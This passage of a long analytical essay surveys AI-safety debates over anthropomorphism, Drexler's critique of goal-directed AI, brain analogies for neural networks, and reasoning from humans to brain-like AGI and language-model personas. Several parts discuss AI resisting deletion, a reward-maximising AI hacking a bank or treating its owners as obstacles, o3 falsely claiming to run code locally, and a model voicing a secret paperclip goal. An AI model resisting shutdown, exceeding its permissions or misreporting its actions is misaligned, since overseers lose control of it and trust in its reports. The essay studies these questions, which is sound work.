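Carl was right about the standard theories, but Roko's point is a problem for anyone who relies on the theorem alone. The alternating program fits Shane's utility function, yet it would do nothing to stop someone from deleting it. So the fact that a utility function describes a system's behaviour is no reason to expect the system to protect itself. Omohundro's conclusions need the stronger assumption that the system predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do.

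Yudkowsky replied that not all minds are good optimisers and that he didn't think humans maximised expected utility. This makes it harder to argue that the rational agent was just a human under another name. But economists had long used the rational agent as a simplified model of people, and the concept could still carry over some human features.

### Drexler's criticism

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this accusation in late 2025. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a question posted online on 28 October, asked what a newer field could learn from AI safety's errors. Drexler answered that AI safety had adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that every sufficiently capable problem solver will resemble an animal. He said this included models of rational agents, because people had invented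 them as idealised models of human actors.

An idea can apply beyond the subject it was developed for. Mathematicians developed probability theory to analyse gambling, and it also works well for molecules. Drexler's criticism is stronger when it concerns the human features that the rational-agent model kept. A rational agent has no human emotions, but it is usually still a single individual with one point of view and lasting preferences. A modern AI product may instead consist of dozens of models that run for one task and then stop.

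Drexler (2025) argued in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that animals inherit a tendency to preserve themselves because evolution selects whole organisms that survive and reproduce. Developers select a network's parameters for how well they perform a task, not for whether the network survives. He thought AI development was more like breeding dogs or cattle than like natural evolution, since developers choose systems that are useful and pleasing to people.

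Drexler agreed with Bostrom that intelligence and goals can vary independently, but drew a different lesson from this, that a highly intelligent system need not have lasting goals of its own. He also pointed out that Omohundro's kind of reasoning applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that merely reason about them. He proposed that separate AIs should draw up plans, evaluate them, carry out limited tasks and check the results, while people make the decisions.

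Drexler revised the essay on 24 January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. *The Resource Frame* states explicitly that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that arguments like Omohundro's are correct when their conditions hold. It also argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because his opponents have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one design that stays under control.

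This is true if the question is whether a safe design is possible. But people can worry about AI without believing that every design is dangerous. Their worry would be justified if one developer built a sufficiently powerful system of the wrong kind, even if everyone else had followed Drexler's advice.

### Goals without evolution

The main reply to Drexler is that AIs can acquire goals without an evolutionary history, because developers train them to get things done. MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) responds to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much. It uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to describe what a system does rather than what it feels. An AI that can finish a month-long project has to keep working towards the result when a supplier lets it down or its first plan fails. Customers will pay more for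 an AI that does this, so developers have a reason to train one. The post calls its own point vague and "almost tautological".

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they concede that an AI has no desires of its own but think people can still reason about it as if it did.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that this confuses two meanings of "goal". He says animals have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while the goals of AI systems are narrow and depend on the situation. If nobody asks a language model for anything, he writes, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". That describes a model waiting for a request, but developers also set up models to work for hours on one instruction, and a timer can give a model its next instruction when nobody is there.

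MIRI's argument works well for persistence within a task, but it doesn't establish a lasting desire for power or survival without evidence about what training produces. An AI might try five ways to book a flight and still not object if someone deletes it afterwards.

*The Selfish Machine* argues that even ruthless market competition needn't favour selfish AIs, because human developers select them with foresight, but says that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Drexler lists several ways AIs might come to pursue goals or protect themselves, including reinforcement learning, imitation of human writing and the pursuit of profit. He thinks developers can deal with these because they depend on particular choices. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* explains that he considers AI agents possible but not a necessary step towards AI that transforms the world.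 He and his opponents therefore disagree mostly about which systems companies will build and how easily anyone can control them.

### What could evidence settle?

People can investigate the empirical parts of this dispute by studying AI systems and the companies that make them, but no experiment can resolve the conceptual parts.

| Question | Kind | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does universal intelligence depend on the reference computer? | Conceptual | Leike and Hutter's proof, which shows that it does |
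| Can great intelligence go with a worthless goal? | Conceptual | Agreement on whether "intelligence" includes wisdom |
| Does every mind maximise utility? | Conceptual | A decision about whether utility can apply to whole histories |
| Does training produce goals that last from one task to the next? | Empirical | Tests of the same system in many unrelated situations |
| Do AIs resist being switched off, and why? | Empirical | Experiments that vary what the AI would lose |
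| Will companies prefer persistent agents to Drexler's limited systems? | Empirical | Records of what they build and sell |

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* usefully separates whether advanced AI will pursue goals by default from whether it will seek power by default, since the first doesn't guarantee the second.

An experiment could also help distinguish the explanations for self-protection. Researchers could give an AI a long task and tell the AI that they will delete it, before it finishes in some trials and afterwards in others. If the AI cares only about the task, Omohundro's reasoning implies that it will resist in the first case but not the second. An AI that has picked up a general wish to survive from human writing might resist in both. If Drexler is right about what ordinary training produces, most systems should not resist in either case unless their instructions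 or training give them a reason to.

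## Did the success of neural networks prove the brain analogy right?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose basic parts began as a simplified model of brain cells. Their success seems to prove people such as Hales right, who wanted an AGI made of many cells working in parallel, and Yudkowsky wrong. In two 2008 essays, "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" and "Failure By Analogy", Yudkowsky argued against expecting a program to be intelligent because it resembles a brain. Critics later quoted the essays as proof that he had failed to foresee the success of neural networks.

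### Lemon glaze on lead

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an alchemist coats a lump of lead with lemon glaze, because gold is yellow, and gets yellow lead. He thought some AI developers were making the same mistake:

1. The human brain is a huge network of neurons working in parallel.
2. The human brain is intelligent.
3. This program is also a network of "neurons" working in parallel.
4. So this program will be intelligent.

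The conclusion doesn't follow, since things that share one property needn't share another. Earthworms, for example, have neurons but lack human intelligence. Yudkowsky added that an artificial neuron resembles a biological one about as closely as a ball bearing resembles a foot. He also suggested that neurons might have little to do with the brain's abilities, and that evolution may have used them only because it couldn't produce transistors.

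He proposed testing an AI design by asking its designer to explain, to someone who had never heard of a brain, how it would produce intelligence. A chip designer can pass the equivalent test by showing step by step, without mentioning an abacus, that the transistors will add numbers. If the chip then calculates that 2 + 2 = 5, the designer can look for the faulty step, whereas someone who expected an AI to be intelligent only because it resembled a brain has no such steps to check.

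This is a sound argument against treating a resemblance as proof, but a resemblance can still be evidence. The economist Robin Hanson made roughly this point in the comments. He thought that someone who understands a subject better may see similar underlying causes where another person sees only a surface similarity.

An invented example shows how both men could be right. Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches to AI, and 10 of them would eventually produce general intelligence. Five of those 10 use networks of simple units, and so do 100 of the 990 that would fail. Then

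chance that any one approach works = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

chance if it uses such a network = 5 ÷ (5 + 100) ≈ 4.8%

The resemblance makes an approach nearly five times as likely to succeed, but it will still very likely fail. With these numbers, a researcher would have a reason to study neural networks, but an investor would have none to believe a company that promised intelligence because its program had neurons. If the failures used neural networks as often as the successes did, the resemblance would not be evidence. Nobody in 2008 knew the real proportions.

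Some commenters doubted that anyone in AI reasoned as badly as Yudkowsky described. In reply, he named the project Artificial Development, which he said had raised millions of dollars. He also said he respected researchers who used neural networks for specific tasks or to understand biological neurons.

### Did he say that neural networks wouldn't work?

The case against Yudkowsky comes mainly from two AI safety researchers, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope. Turner objected to a passage in which Yudkowsky said that nobody should expect a neural network to think unless it resembles human brains as closely as human brains resemble each other. Turner argued that, by the same reasoning, a flying machine would have to be as much like a bird as birds are like one another, which aeroplanes disprove. He thought the rise of neural networks was possibly the most important thing for an intelligence researcher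 to have predicted.

Pope quoted the same passage in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a long reply to a podcast interview. He grouped Yudkowsky with experts who had doubted deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Classical theory implied that a network with far more adjustable connections than it seemed to need would memorise its examples and learn nothing general, but in practice such networks learn very well.

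Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had attacked a bad reason for believing in neural networks, not the networks themselves. On their reading, a network has to be very similar to a brain before the brain's success is evidence that the network will work, but a less similar network may still work for other reasons. Yudkowsky used aeroplanes to make this point, so he can't have believed that only close copies succeed.

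The defenders are right about that passage, which concerns what a person should expect. Pope partly accepted this, adding that Yudkowsky was "more precisely" dismissing an argument based on the brain. Turner later edited his comment to clarify that the dismissal of neural networks was his own interpretation.

Yudkowsky's other writing is harder to defend. In 2007 he mocked neural networks as a supposedly revolutionary idea that had been around for three decades without producing general intelligence. In a comment, he called himself "no fan of neurons". Turner collected remarks like these and asked whether someone who expected neural networks to succeed would have written them.

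In another essay from 2008, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky listed five ways in which people hoped to build an AI without understanding intelligence:

- They could run the most advanced neural network algorithms on very powerful computers.
- Intelligence might emerge from the internet.
- They could put an enormous amount of knowledge into a computer.
- They could build an exact duplicate of a human brain.
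- They could evolve an AI by natural selection.

He accepted that the last two would work with enough time and resources, but was plainly sceptical about the others. Yet developers came close to combining the first and third by training large networks on a great deal of human writing.

Yudkowsky did take the possibility of success more seriously in his 2008 chapter on AI risk. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which people have powerful, mature AI techniques that they can't use to build a safe AI. His examples included neural networks, because users can't tell how the networks reach their decisions. This is good evidence that he didn't rule out neural networks becoming powerful, and that he objected to them separately on safety grounds.

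Some of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested that he might have foreseen the success of neural networks and kept quiet to avoid encouraging dangerous research. Turner replied that Yudkowsky could have published a cryptographic hash of the prediction, which would have kept it secret at the time but let people check it later, or could have said nothing about neural networks instead of disparaging them. Yudkowsky may have foreseen their success, but he deserves no credit for it because nobody can find the prediction.

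The writer Gwern Branwen, who became known for arguing early that neural networks would keep improving as they got bigger, thought that Yudkowsky had mainly got the timing wrong. Branwen had made the same mistake, and recalled how "astonishingly unimpressive" neural networks were in 2008. Almost everyone in their circle thought that useful ones were a very long way off, which makes the error more forgivable. Yudkowsky admitted a later version of it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought its design could and agreeing that his intuition had been wrong.

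In "Failure By Analogy" and related essays, Yudkowsky also kept his earlier assumption that people need to understand a mind to build it, and compared AI developers to people who want to build a flying machine but have no concept of lift. A commenter replied that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke, rather than heat, made it rise. They could see whether each balloon flew, so they could improve the design despite having the wrong theory. Developers of neural networks can similarly measure how often a network predicts the next word correctly and keep whatever changes raise the score, even if they can't explain why the changes help.

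### Did expecting human-like AI work better?

Jacob Cannell, who had argued for years that AGI would be brain-like, wrote that people who expected AI to be human-like had "absolutely trounced" those who warned against anthropomorphism. He said they had correctly predicted the success of deep learning, which he described as reverse-engineering the brain. They had also predicted that an AGI would need a long education and have many human limitations.

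Cannell based part of his case on a dispute about the brain. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he contrasted two theories. In one, associated with Cosmides and Tooby, genes specify many specialised mental parts. In the other, a general learning system acquires most of its abilities during life. Cannell favoured the second and counted the unexpected success of deep learning as indirect support for it.

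Yudkowsky based much of his 2002 design on Cosmides and Tooby's theory, so Cannell's argument applies directly to that design. Pope points out that the transformer, a kind of network designed for language, can also learn to recognise images, process sound and play games with almost no changes. An AI therefore doesn't need separately designed parts for each sense, although Yudkowsky had thought it did. But this shows only that a general learner can acquire these skills, and the human brain may still acquire them another way.

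Cannell and Pope also disagree about how deep learning came to resemble the brain. Pope says most of the researchers were looking for whatever learned language well, not trying to copy the brain. They arrived at a method he considers similar to the brain's, in which a system learns mostly by predicting its input and then a little from reward. He thinks few methods work, so evolution and engineers found the same one. If he is right, the resemblance resulted from the search and did not guide it.

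Pope's evidence for this convergence is uneven. He cites experiments in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks and the combination still worked. In another experiment, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 of them. These results suggest that similar networks trained on similar data end up alike, but the researchers didn't compare any network with a brain. Pope also lists learning rules inspired by biological neurons among the many ideas researchers tried that mostly didn't work very well, so copying the brain more closely apparently didn't make AI better.

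Sceptics have also used the brain to argue that AI must be very hard to build, because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that evolution tends to make things complex and mysterious even when a simple design would work almost as well. He wrote that his brain would look just as it does even if AI required only a simple network ten times as large as his brain.

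This is a good answer to the sceptics, but it also weakens Cannell's position. If evolution adds complications that engineers don't need, the brain is a poor guide to which features a machine should have. Cannell has also argued that the brain is close to the best learning machine possible on 10 watts, so any practical AGI would have to be roughly brain-like. But developers weren't limited to 10 watts, because they could use data centres.

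### What did the Wright brothers learn from birds?

According to Yudkowsky, the Wright brothers did not consider their aeroplane's likeness to a bird when they calculated that it would fly. A critic replied that their main innovation, steering by twisting the wings, came directly from birds. Twisting the wings made one side produce more lift, so the machine rolled towards the other. Gliders already existed, so the problem of staying in the air was partly solved. The problem of control was still unsolved, and other inventors were thinking of something like a ship's rudder.

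The Wright brothers left conflicting accounts of whether they learned from birds. Wilbur wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. About forty years later, Orville denied that they had learned anything useful from birds. He compared learning to fly from a bird to learning a trick from a magician, because you can easily see how it is done only when you know what to look for.

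Wilbur's letter is better evidence because he wrote it while the brothers were working on the problem. Still, it supports only a limited kind of copying. The brothers took one feature that birds use for control, built it in a form that no bird has, and found that it worked by testing it on kites and gliders. They also tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

Yudkowsky did not object to borrowing of this kind. In another 2008 essay, he praised a robot that ran on about twenty artificial neurons copied from biology, because its builders had a separate equation for each neuron and knew how the whole network worked. Modern developers borrowed in a third way. They took a few ideas from the brain without understanding either the brain or the finished networks, and used tests to find out which ideas were useful.

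### What did modern networks take from the brain?

| Feature | Connection with brains or animals | What engineers did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Simple units that add up weighted signals | In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons this way | Most units now pass on a number instead of firing in pulses |
| Layers that detect increasingly complex features | The visual system has successive stages | A language model's layers all have the same basic design |
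| Convolution, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image | Cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small areas | One detector serves the whole image |
| Learning from reward | Psychologists had studied it in animals | Programs can practise millions of times |
| Backpropagation | No brain is known to use it in this form | It came from calculus |
| The transformer | No direct model | Its designers wanted better and faster translation |
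| Training on text | People also learn from language | Models start with text and need far more of it |

Convolution is the best example of a useful idea borrowed from the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one small part of the scene, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima imitated this arrangement in a 1980 network called the neocognitron, and Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks to read handwriting.

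It saves an enormous number of connections. Suppose an image is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the next layer has a unit for each pixel. Connecting every unit to every pixel takes

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights

A detector that looks at 3 × 3 pixels needs only nine weights, because the network uses the same nine at every position in the image. A brain can't share weights this way, since each part of the visual field has its own cells with their own synapses. So the engineers kept the idea of local detectors but implemented it in a way that biology can't.

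The method that trains these networks owes much less to the brain. A tiny network with one weight shows how it works. The weight w is 3 and the input is 2, so the output is 6, but the correct answer is 10. The squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with the weight:

2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16

Raising the weight therefore reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 3 + 0.16 = 3.16, and the output improves to 6.32. Backpropagation does this for every weight in a large network. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the strength of each connection to calculate how much the earlier weights contributed to the error.

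Signals cross most synapses in only one direction, and neuroscientists know of no matching set of connections that would carry backpropagation's exact corrections back. Some researchers have proposed that brains achieve something similar by other means. But engineers adopted backpropagation because it worked, at a time when no one had shown that brains do anything like it.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is also an engineering invention. For each word, it calculates how much to use the information from other words. In "The dog dropped the ball in the park because it was tired", suppose a trained network gives "dog" a score of 2 as a match for "it", and gives "ball" and "park" 0. If these were the only candidates, the weight on "dog" would be

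e² ÷ (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) = 7.39 ÷ 9.39 ≈ 79%

The network does this for every word at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Its designers called the process "attention", a loose comparison with human attention that gives no reason to think the two work alike.

The training material differs too. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 225 billion words. A child encounters perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, about 2,000 times fewer, but also sees, touches and moves through the world the words describe. Hawkins and Bostrom had both imagined a machine that would learn from its senses, much as an animal or a child does, but language models began with text people had already written.

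Neural networks have improved so much since 1990 because of faster chips, more data and better training methods. Their resemblance to the brain can't explain the improvement, because artificial neurons were at least as brain-like then as they are now. But nobody has shown that the neuron-like parts were unnecessary. No other kind of program has reached a similar level of general ability, though companies have spent far less on the alternatives.

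### Do trained networks end up working like brains?

Even if developers borrowed little from the brain, training might lead networks to the same solutions as evolution. Grid cells seemed to be an example. These neurons, discovered in rats, fire when the animal is at any of the points in a triangular grid across the floor, and they probably help it keep track of where it is. In 2018 researchers reported that artificial networks trained to track their position had developed units with similar patterns.

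Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, checked how often this happens by training more than 11,000 networks on the task, with varied designs and settings. Nearly all the networks learned to track their position, but only about 10% developed anything like grid cells, even when one such unit was enough for a network to count.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers represented the correct position during training. Grid-like patterns appeared when they chose particular representations, with carefully adjusted settings that had little support in biology, so the earlier networks had not simply discovered the brain's solution. This is strong evidence that two systems can learn the same skill in different ways, and that similar performance is not enough to infer a similar mechanism. The finding doesn't refute Pope's claim of convergence,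 which concerns general methods of learning rather than individual cells.

Language models resemble the brain in one measurable way. Researchers record the brain activity of people reading or listening to sentences, and give a model the same sentences. They then look for a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity, and test it on new sentences. The predictions are much better than chance.

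If neural networks succeeded because they were like the brain, bigger and better models should match it more closely. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. The models' match with the brain's language areas tracked their knowledge of grammar more closely than their knowledge of the world or ability to reason. Once models became better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement no longer reliably came with a closer match.

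Larger models didn't reliably match the brain data better either, after the researchers corrected for a statistical advantage. A larger model provides more internal measurements, so a formula has more chances to find some that fit the data. The models in this study were small by the standards of 2026, and the brain areas handle language rather than thought in general. Other areas might match a reasoning model better. But on this evidence, models kept improving without becoming more like the brain's language areas.

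A good match between brain activity and a language model's activity is also only limited evidence that the two work alike. Both have to register whether a word is a noun, for example, so activity in one can help predict activity in the other even if they recognise nouns by completely different processes.

### Proving a theorem and writing a report

By late 2026, AI had an unusual mixture of strengths and weaknesses. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann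 Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Three days before the release, Epoch AI had published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

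People who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis might also write a poor report, but most employers would expect them to learn Epoch's work fairly quickly. It would be a mistake to expect the same of these models. Pope noticed a simpler example in 2023, when GPT-4 beat most people in many difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence.

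Some of the weaknesses do look human, as Cannell predicted. Epoch found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, a fault many human authors share. But the combination seems unfamiliar. Goertzel and Pennachin had avoided the term "human-level intelligence" for much the same reason.

Differences in training probably explain part of this pattern. A computer can check a proof in Lean and show which step fails, so developers can reward a model for correct mathematics millions of times without asking a mathematician. No program can reliably check whether a report includes the most important result in a set of data. People have to judge that, which is slower and more expensive, and they often disagree.

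## When can safety researchers reason from people to machines?

Language models can prove famous theorems and still write poor reports, so a fact about people doesn't necessarily hold for them. Yet *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of AGI should draw much more on humans and other animals, because theirs is "the only existing instance of general intelligence". Hales used nearly the same argument in 2002 as a reason to copy the brain. Both arguments have the same weakness, because one example can't show which of its traits other minds will share. To predict a machine's behaviour from people's behaviour, researchers need a reason to expect that machine to share the relevant trait, and that reason usually comes from how the machine was made.

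### A copy of one brain

Whole brain emulation is the easiest case to judge, although nobody has yet emulated a human brain. An accurate emulation of a particular woman ought to begin with her memories, habits and motives, so both her friends' knowledge of her and psychologists' findings about people in general would be good evidence about it.

In *Two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that observations of people carry over directly to a machine only if it is "inside the human distribution in every respect". He was discussing looser imitations of the brain, but the condition is useful for emulations too. An emulation might meet it when first switched on but stop meeting it soon afterwards. If it ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain, a ten-second pause in a conversation would last nearly three hours of its own time. Its owner could also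 make a hundred copies of it, or restart it every morning from the previous day's version. Research on prisoners in isolation might help to predict how it would cope with the waiting, but psychologists have not studied people who work alongside copies of themselves.

The emulation might also lack a body, which was one of Wang's reasons for doubting that a faithful copy of a brain would behave like the original person. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes mentions Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. Nolan is a better example than Hawking, and his case suggests that a mind can develop well with very little control of a body. But Nolan's body still got hungry and tired, so his case is little help in predicting the motives of a mind with no body.

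A faithful emulation of a person would include the person's faults. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI wouldn't retaliate unless somebody had built in the machinery for revenge, but an emulation would copy that machinery from the human brain. Evidence from people therefore supports some fears about emulations as well as some hopes.

### When designers copy a mechanism

In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly (2017) defended comparisons with humans for a broader class of machines, "neuromorphic" AGIs that imitate the essential computations of human thought. This is close to what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, a future AGI with learning algorithms similar to the human brain's.

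The designers of a neuromorphic AGI would deliberately copy the mechanisms behind human behaviour, which they know about mainly from studying people. What a mechanism does in people is therefore evidence of what it will do in the machine. Jilk and his co-authors called this reasoning anthropomorphic, but it isn't a mistake in the way anthropomorphism usually is, because the shared mechanism gives evidence for it.

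They were most interested in basic drives, which influence a child before it has concepts or language. They thought that drives towards company and cooperation, which help children learn from other people, might be necessary for an AGI to become intelligent at all and could also make it friendly to people.

They also suggested copying the way human rewards fade once a person has had enough. Suppose a machine gets 1 unit of reward for its first paperclip and half as much for each further one as for the one before. However many it makes, its total reward stays below 2:

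1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … < 2

Twenty paperclips give the machine more than 99.999% of the maximum, so it has almost no reason to turn a planet into paperclips. But it might still have a reason to seize the factory if that made it slightly more certain of getting its first twenty.

The paper also questioned Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because a brain-like machine's drives and its ability to think would depend on each other. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who made a claim only about what is possible, but it is relevant to which combinations of intelligence and goals a brain-like design would be likely to produce.

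The argument's main limitation is that it covers only what the designers copy. One of the paper's four authors later wrote in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that he still accepted much of its logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he had only half accepted at the time. He had come to think that an AGI probably wouldn't have human social instincts, because they would be so hard to reverse-engineer. He added that even people with those instincts behave well mostly within a particular society, and an AGI wouldn't live in that society as a person does. This second reason is more worrying because it would apply even if the engineers copied everything correctly.

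### Who chooses the rewards?

Byrnes has worked out in much more detail what copying the brain would and wouldn't provide. In *Two subsystems*, also revised in January 2026, he divides the brain by how each part gets its abilities. The part he calls the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, produces useless output early in life and becomes useful by learning. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains reactions that genes specify in advance. He calls this the Steering Subsystem because it sends out the rewards that determine what the rest of the brain learns to pursue.

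One of his examples shows why an animal needs both. A mouse runs away from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. The genes can't attach this reaction to a bird-detecting neuron in the visual cortex, because the cortex hasn't yet learned to detect anything and it isn't predictable which neuron will come to detect birds. So the mouse has a second, cruder visual system in its brainstem, with a built-in connection to its escape response.

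On this theory, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning machinery. A squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to win status largely because their brainstems reward different things. Programmers who built a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, the part of the program that decides what counts as a reward, and they could put anything there. Byrnes sorts the possibilities into three groups:

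| Kind of drive | Example | Would developers include it by default? | What evidence from people is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, at least early in training | Yes | Useful, if the drive works in the same way |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, fear of spiders | No, because they would first have to find out how the brain produces them | Useful only if they succeed in copying the drive |
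| Drives that no animal has | Increasing the balance of a bank account | Yes, because they are easy to write and work well at first | Very little |

For example, a weak AI rewarded for increasing a bank balance might learn to sell things. A more capable one might discover that it can also borrow money or hack into the bank's website, and then that its owners are the main obstacle to a larger balance. Even if its cortex-like part learned exactly as a human cortex does, that would not make the AI any kinder.

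Byrnes uses evidence from people to argue that social instincts aren't necessary for general intelligence. Some sociopaths understand science, language and other people well enough to carry out elaborate plans, and can correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but have little desire to act on the answers. People with autism and a patient missing her amygdala also have general intelligence, although their social instincts differ from the usual ones and from each other's. Comparing different minds provides much better evidence than appealing to the human brain as the only example of general intelligence, but these comparisons don't cover every case. As Byrnes says, sociopaths still have some social instincts, and they grew up among people who had the rest.

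Byrnes also criticises Hawkins, who accepts a similar division of the brain but isn't worried. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that he only wants to copy the cortex, which has no more goals of its own than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody can use a cortex without attaching something that gives it goals, so the safety of the cortex alone is irrelevant. This is a good reply to anyone planning to build an agent, and it shows why Hawkins's decision to leave out human emotions does little to show that an AI would be safe.

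Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides and Tooby, would strongly disagree with the theory that the cortex starts without built-in knowledge. If they are right, a machine that copied only the brain's general learning rules would lack even more of what makes people human than Byrnes supposes. His conclusion about values would still hold, but he might be wrong that such a machine could become generally intelligent.

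### Would a loving family help?

Byrnes questions the common suggestion of raising an AGI as a child. He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees affectionately in their homes, and that some of these animals grew up to maul someone. He quotes Yudkowsky's older argument that children respond to kindness with kindness because they have machinery for doing so. An AI built only to maximise paperclips lacks this machinery, so it would still maximise paperclips if loving parents raised it.

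Jilk and his co-authors avoided this mistake, since they wanted designers to copy the social instincts first and provide the upbringing afterwards. Byrnes thinks that this would probably work but might be impractical. He supposes that a computer could run a brain-like AGI at 1,000 times human speed, so that 20 years of experience would take about a week. If training also needed 5,000 hours of conversation with a person at normal speed, those conversations alone would take

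5,000 ÷ (24 × 7) ≈ 30 weeks

without a break. A company that decided, rightly or wrongly, to skip them would finish far sooner. Developers could save some time by letting many copies talk to different people and then combining what they learned, and Byrnes suggests that an AGI might learn much of what it needs by watching videos of people.

Even copied instincts and a good upbringing wouldn't fully determine what the machine valued. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of someone who takes pride in an encyclopaedic knowledge of Disney princesses. They may have acquired it because older children at school admired it, or because they loved the films and that love gradually became part of how they saw themselves. Both are human ways of coming to value something, but a machine that adopts whatever its companions admire could end up with very different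 values when its companions change.

Byrnes therefore distinguishes an easy and a hard argument that a brain-like AGI with social instincts would be safe. The easy argument is that the AGI is just like a person, so it will behave like one. This fails because the AGI will have had an unusual childhood and imperfectly copied instincts, and perhaps ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain. The hard argument requires a theory of how instincts and experience together produce human morality, detailed enough to predict what happens when an engineer changes either. Nobody has such a theory yet, so researchers can use evidence from people to get ideas about what to build, but not to show that the result is safe.

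### Characters learned from text

Language models learn in a less brain-like way than the AGI Byrnes imagines, but they learn from a huge amount of written human behaviour. So a language model may act more like a person than a brain-like AGI would.

Byrnes warns against reasoning from language models to an AGI that learns by seeking rewards. He thinks language models get most of their abilities from a kind of imitation that doesn't exist in biology, in which predicting what someone would write is the same as writing it. A person, by contrast, can predict a pianist's next note without being able to play it. He thinks this explains why chatbots often follow instructions sensibly, and why their good behaviour is no evidence about how such an AGI would behave. The distinction is useful but less sharp than it was, because developers now also train language models extensively with rewards.

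*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what is human-like about these systems. Its authors work at Anthropic and are describing their own company's products, and they say the idea isn't original. During pre-training, a network learns to predict text of every kind. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to represent what each of them wants. In this way it learns to produce many different characters, or personas. In post-training, developers reward good replies in conversations between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one of the characters the network can already produce.

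Some safety researchers distinguish the network from the character it produces, the Assistant. It may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and desires to the network, just as it would be to attribute Hamlet's desires to the paper he is printed on. But it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, because the network uses something like a model of the Assistant's desires to predict what the Assistant will say next.

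Several incidents fit this account. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. There is no obvious reason why training for good performance would produce panic that makes performance worse, but a network trained on text about people under pressure might well produce it.

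A language model's character doesn't have to resemble a realistic person. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was "making paperclips". No human has this ambition, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. The likely source is the many stories and essays about dangerous AI that use paperclips as their example. So the best evidence about a language model's character may be what people write, including about machines, rather than how people behave.

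### From insecure code to world domination

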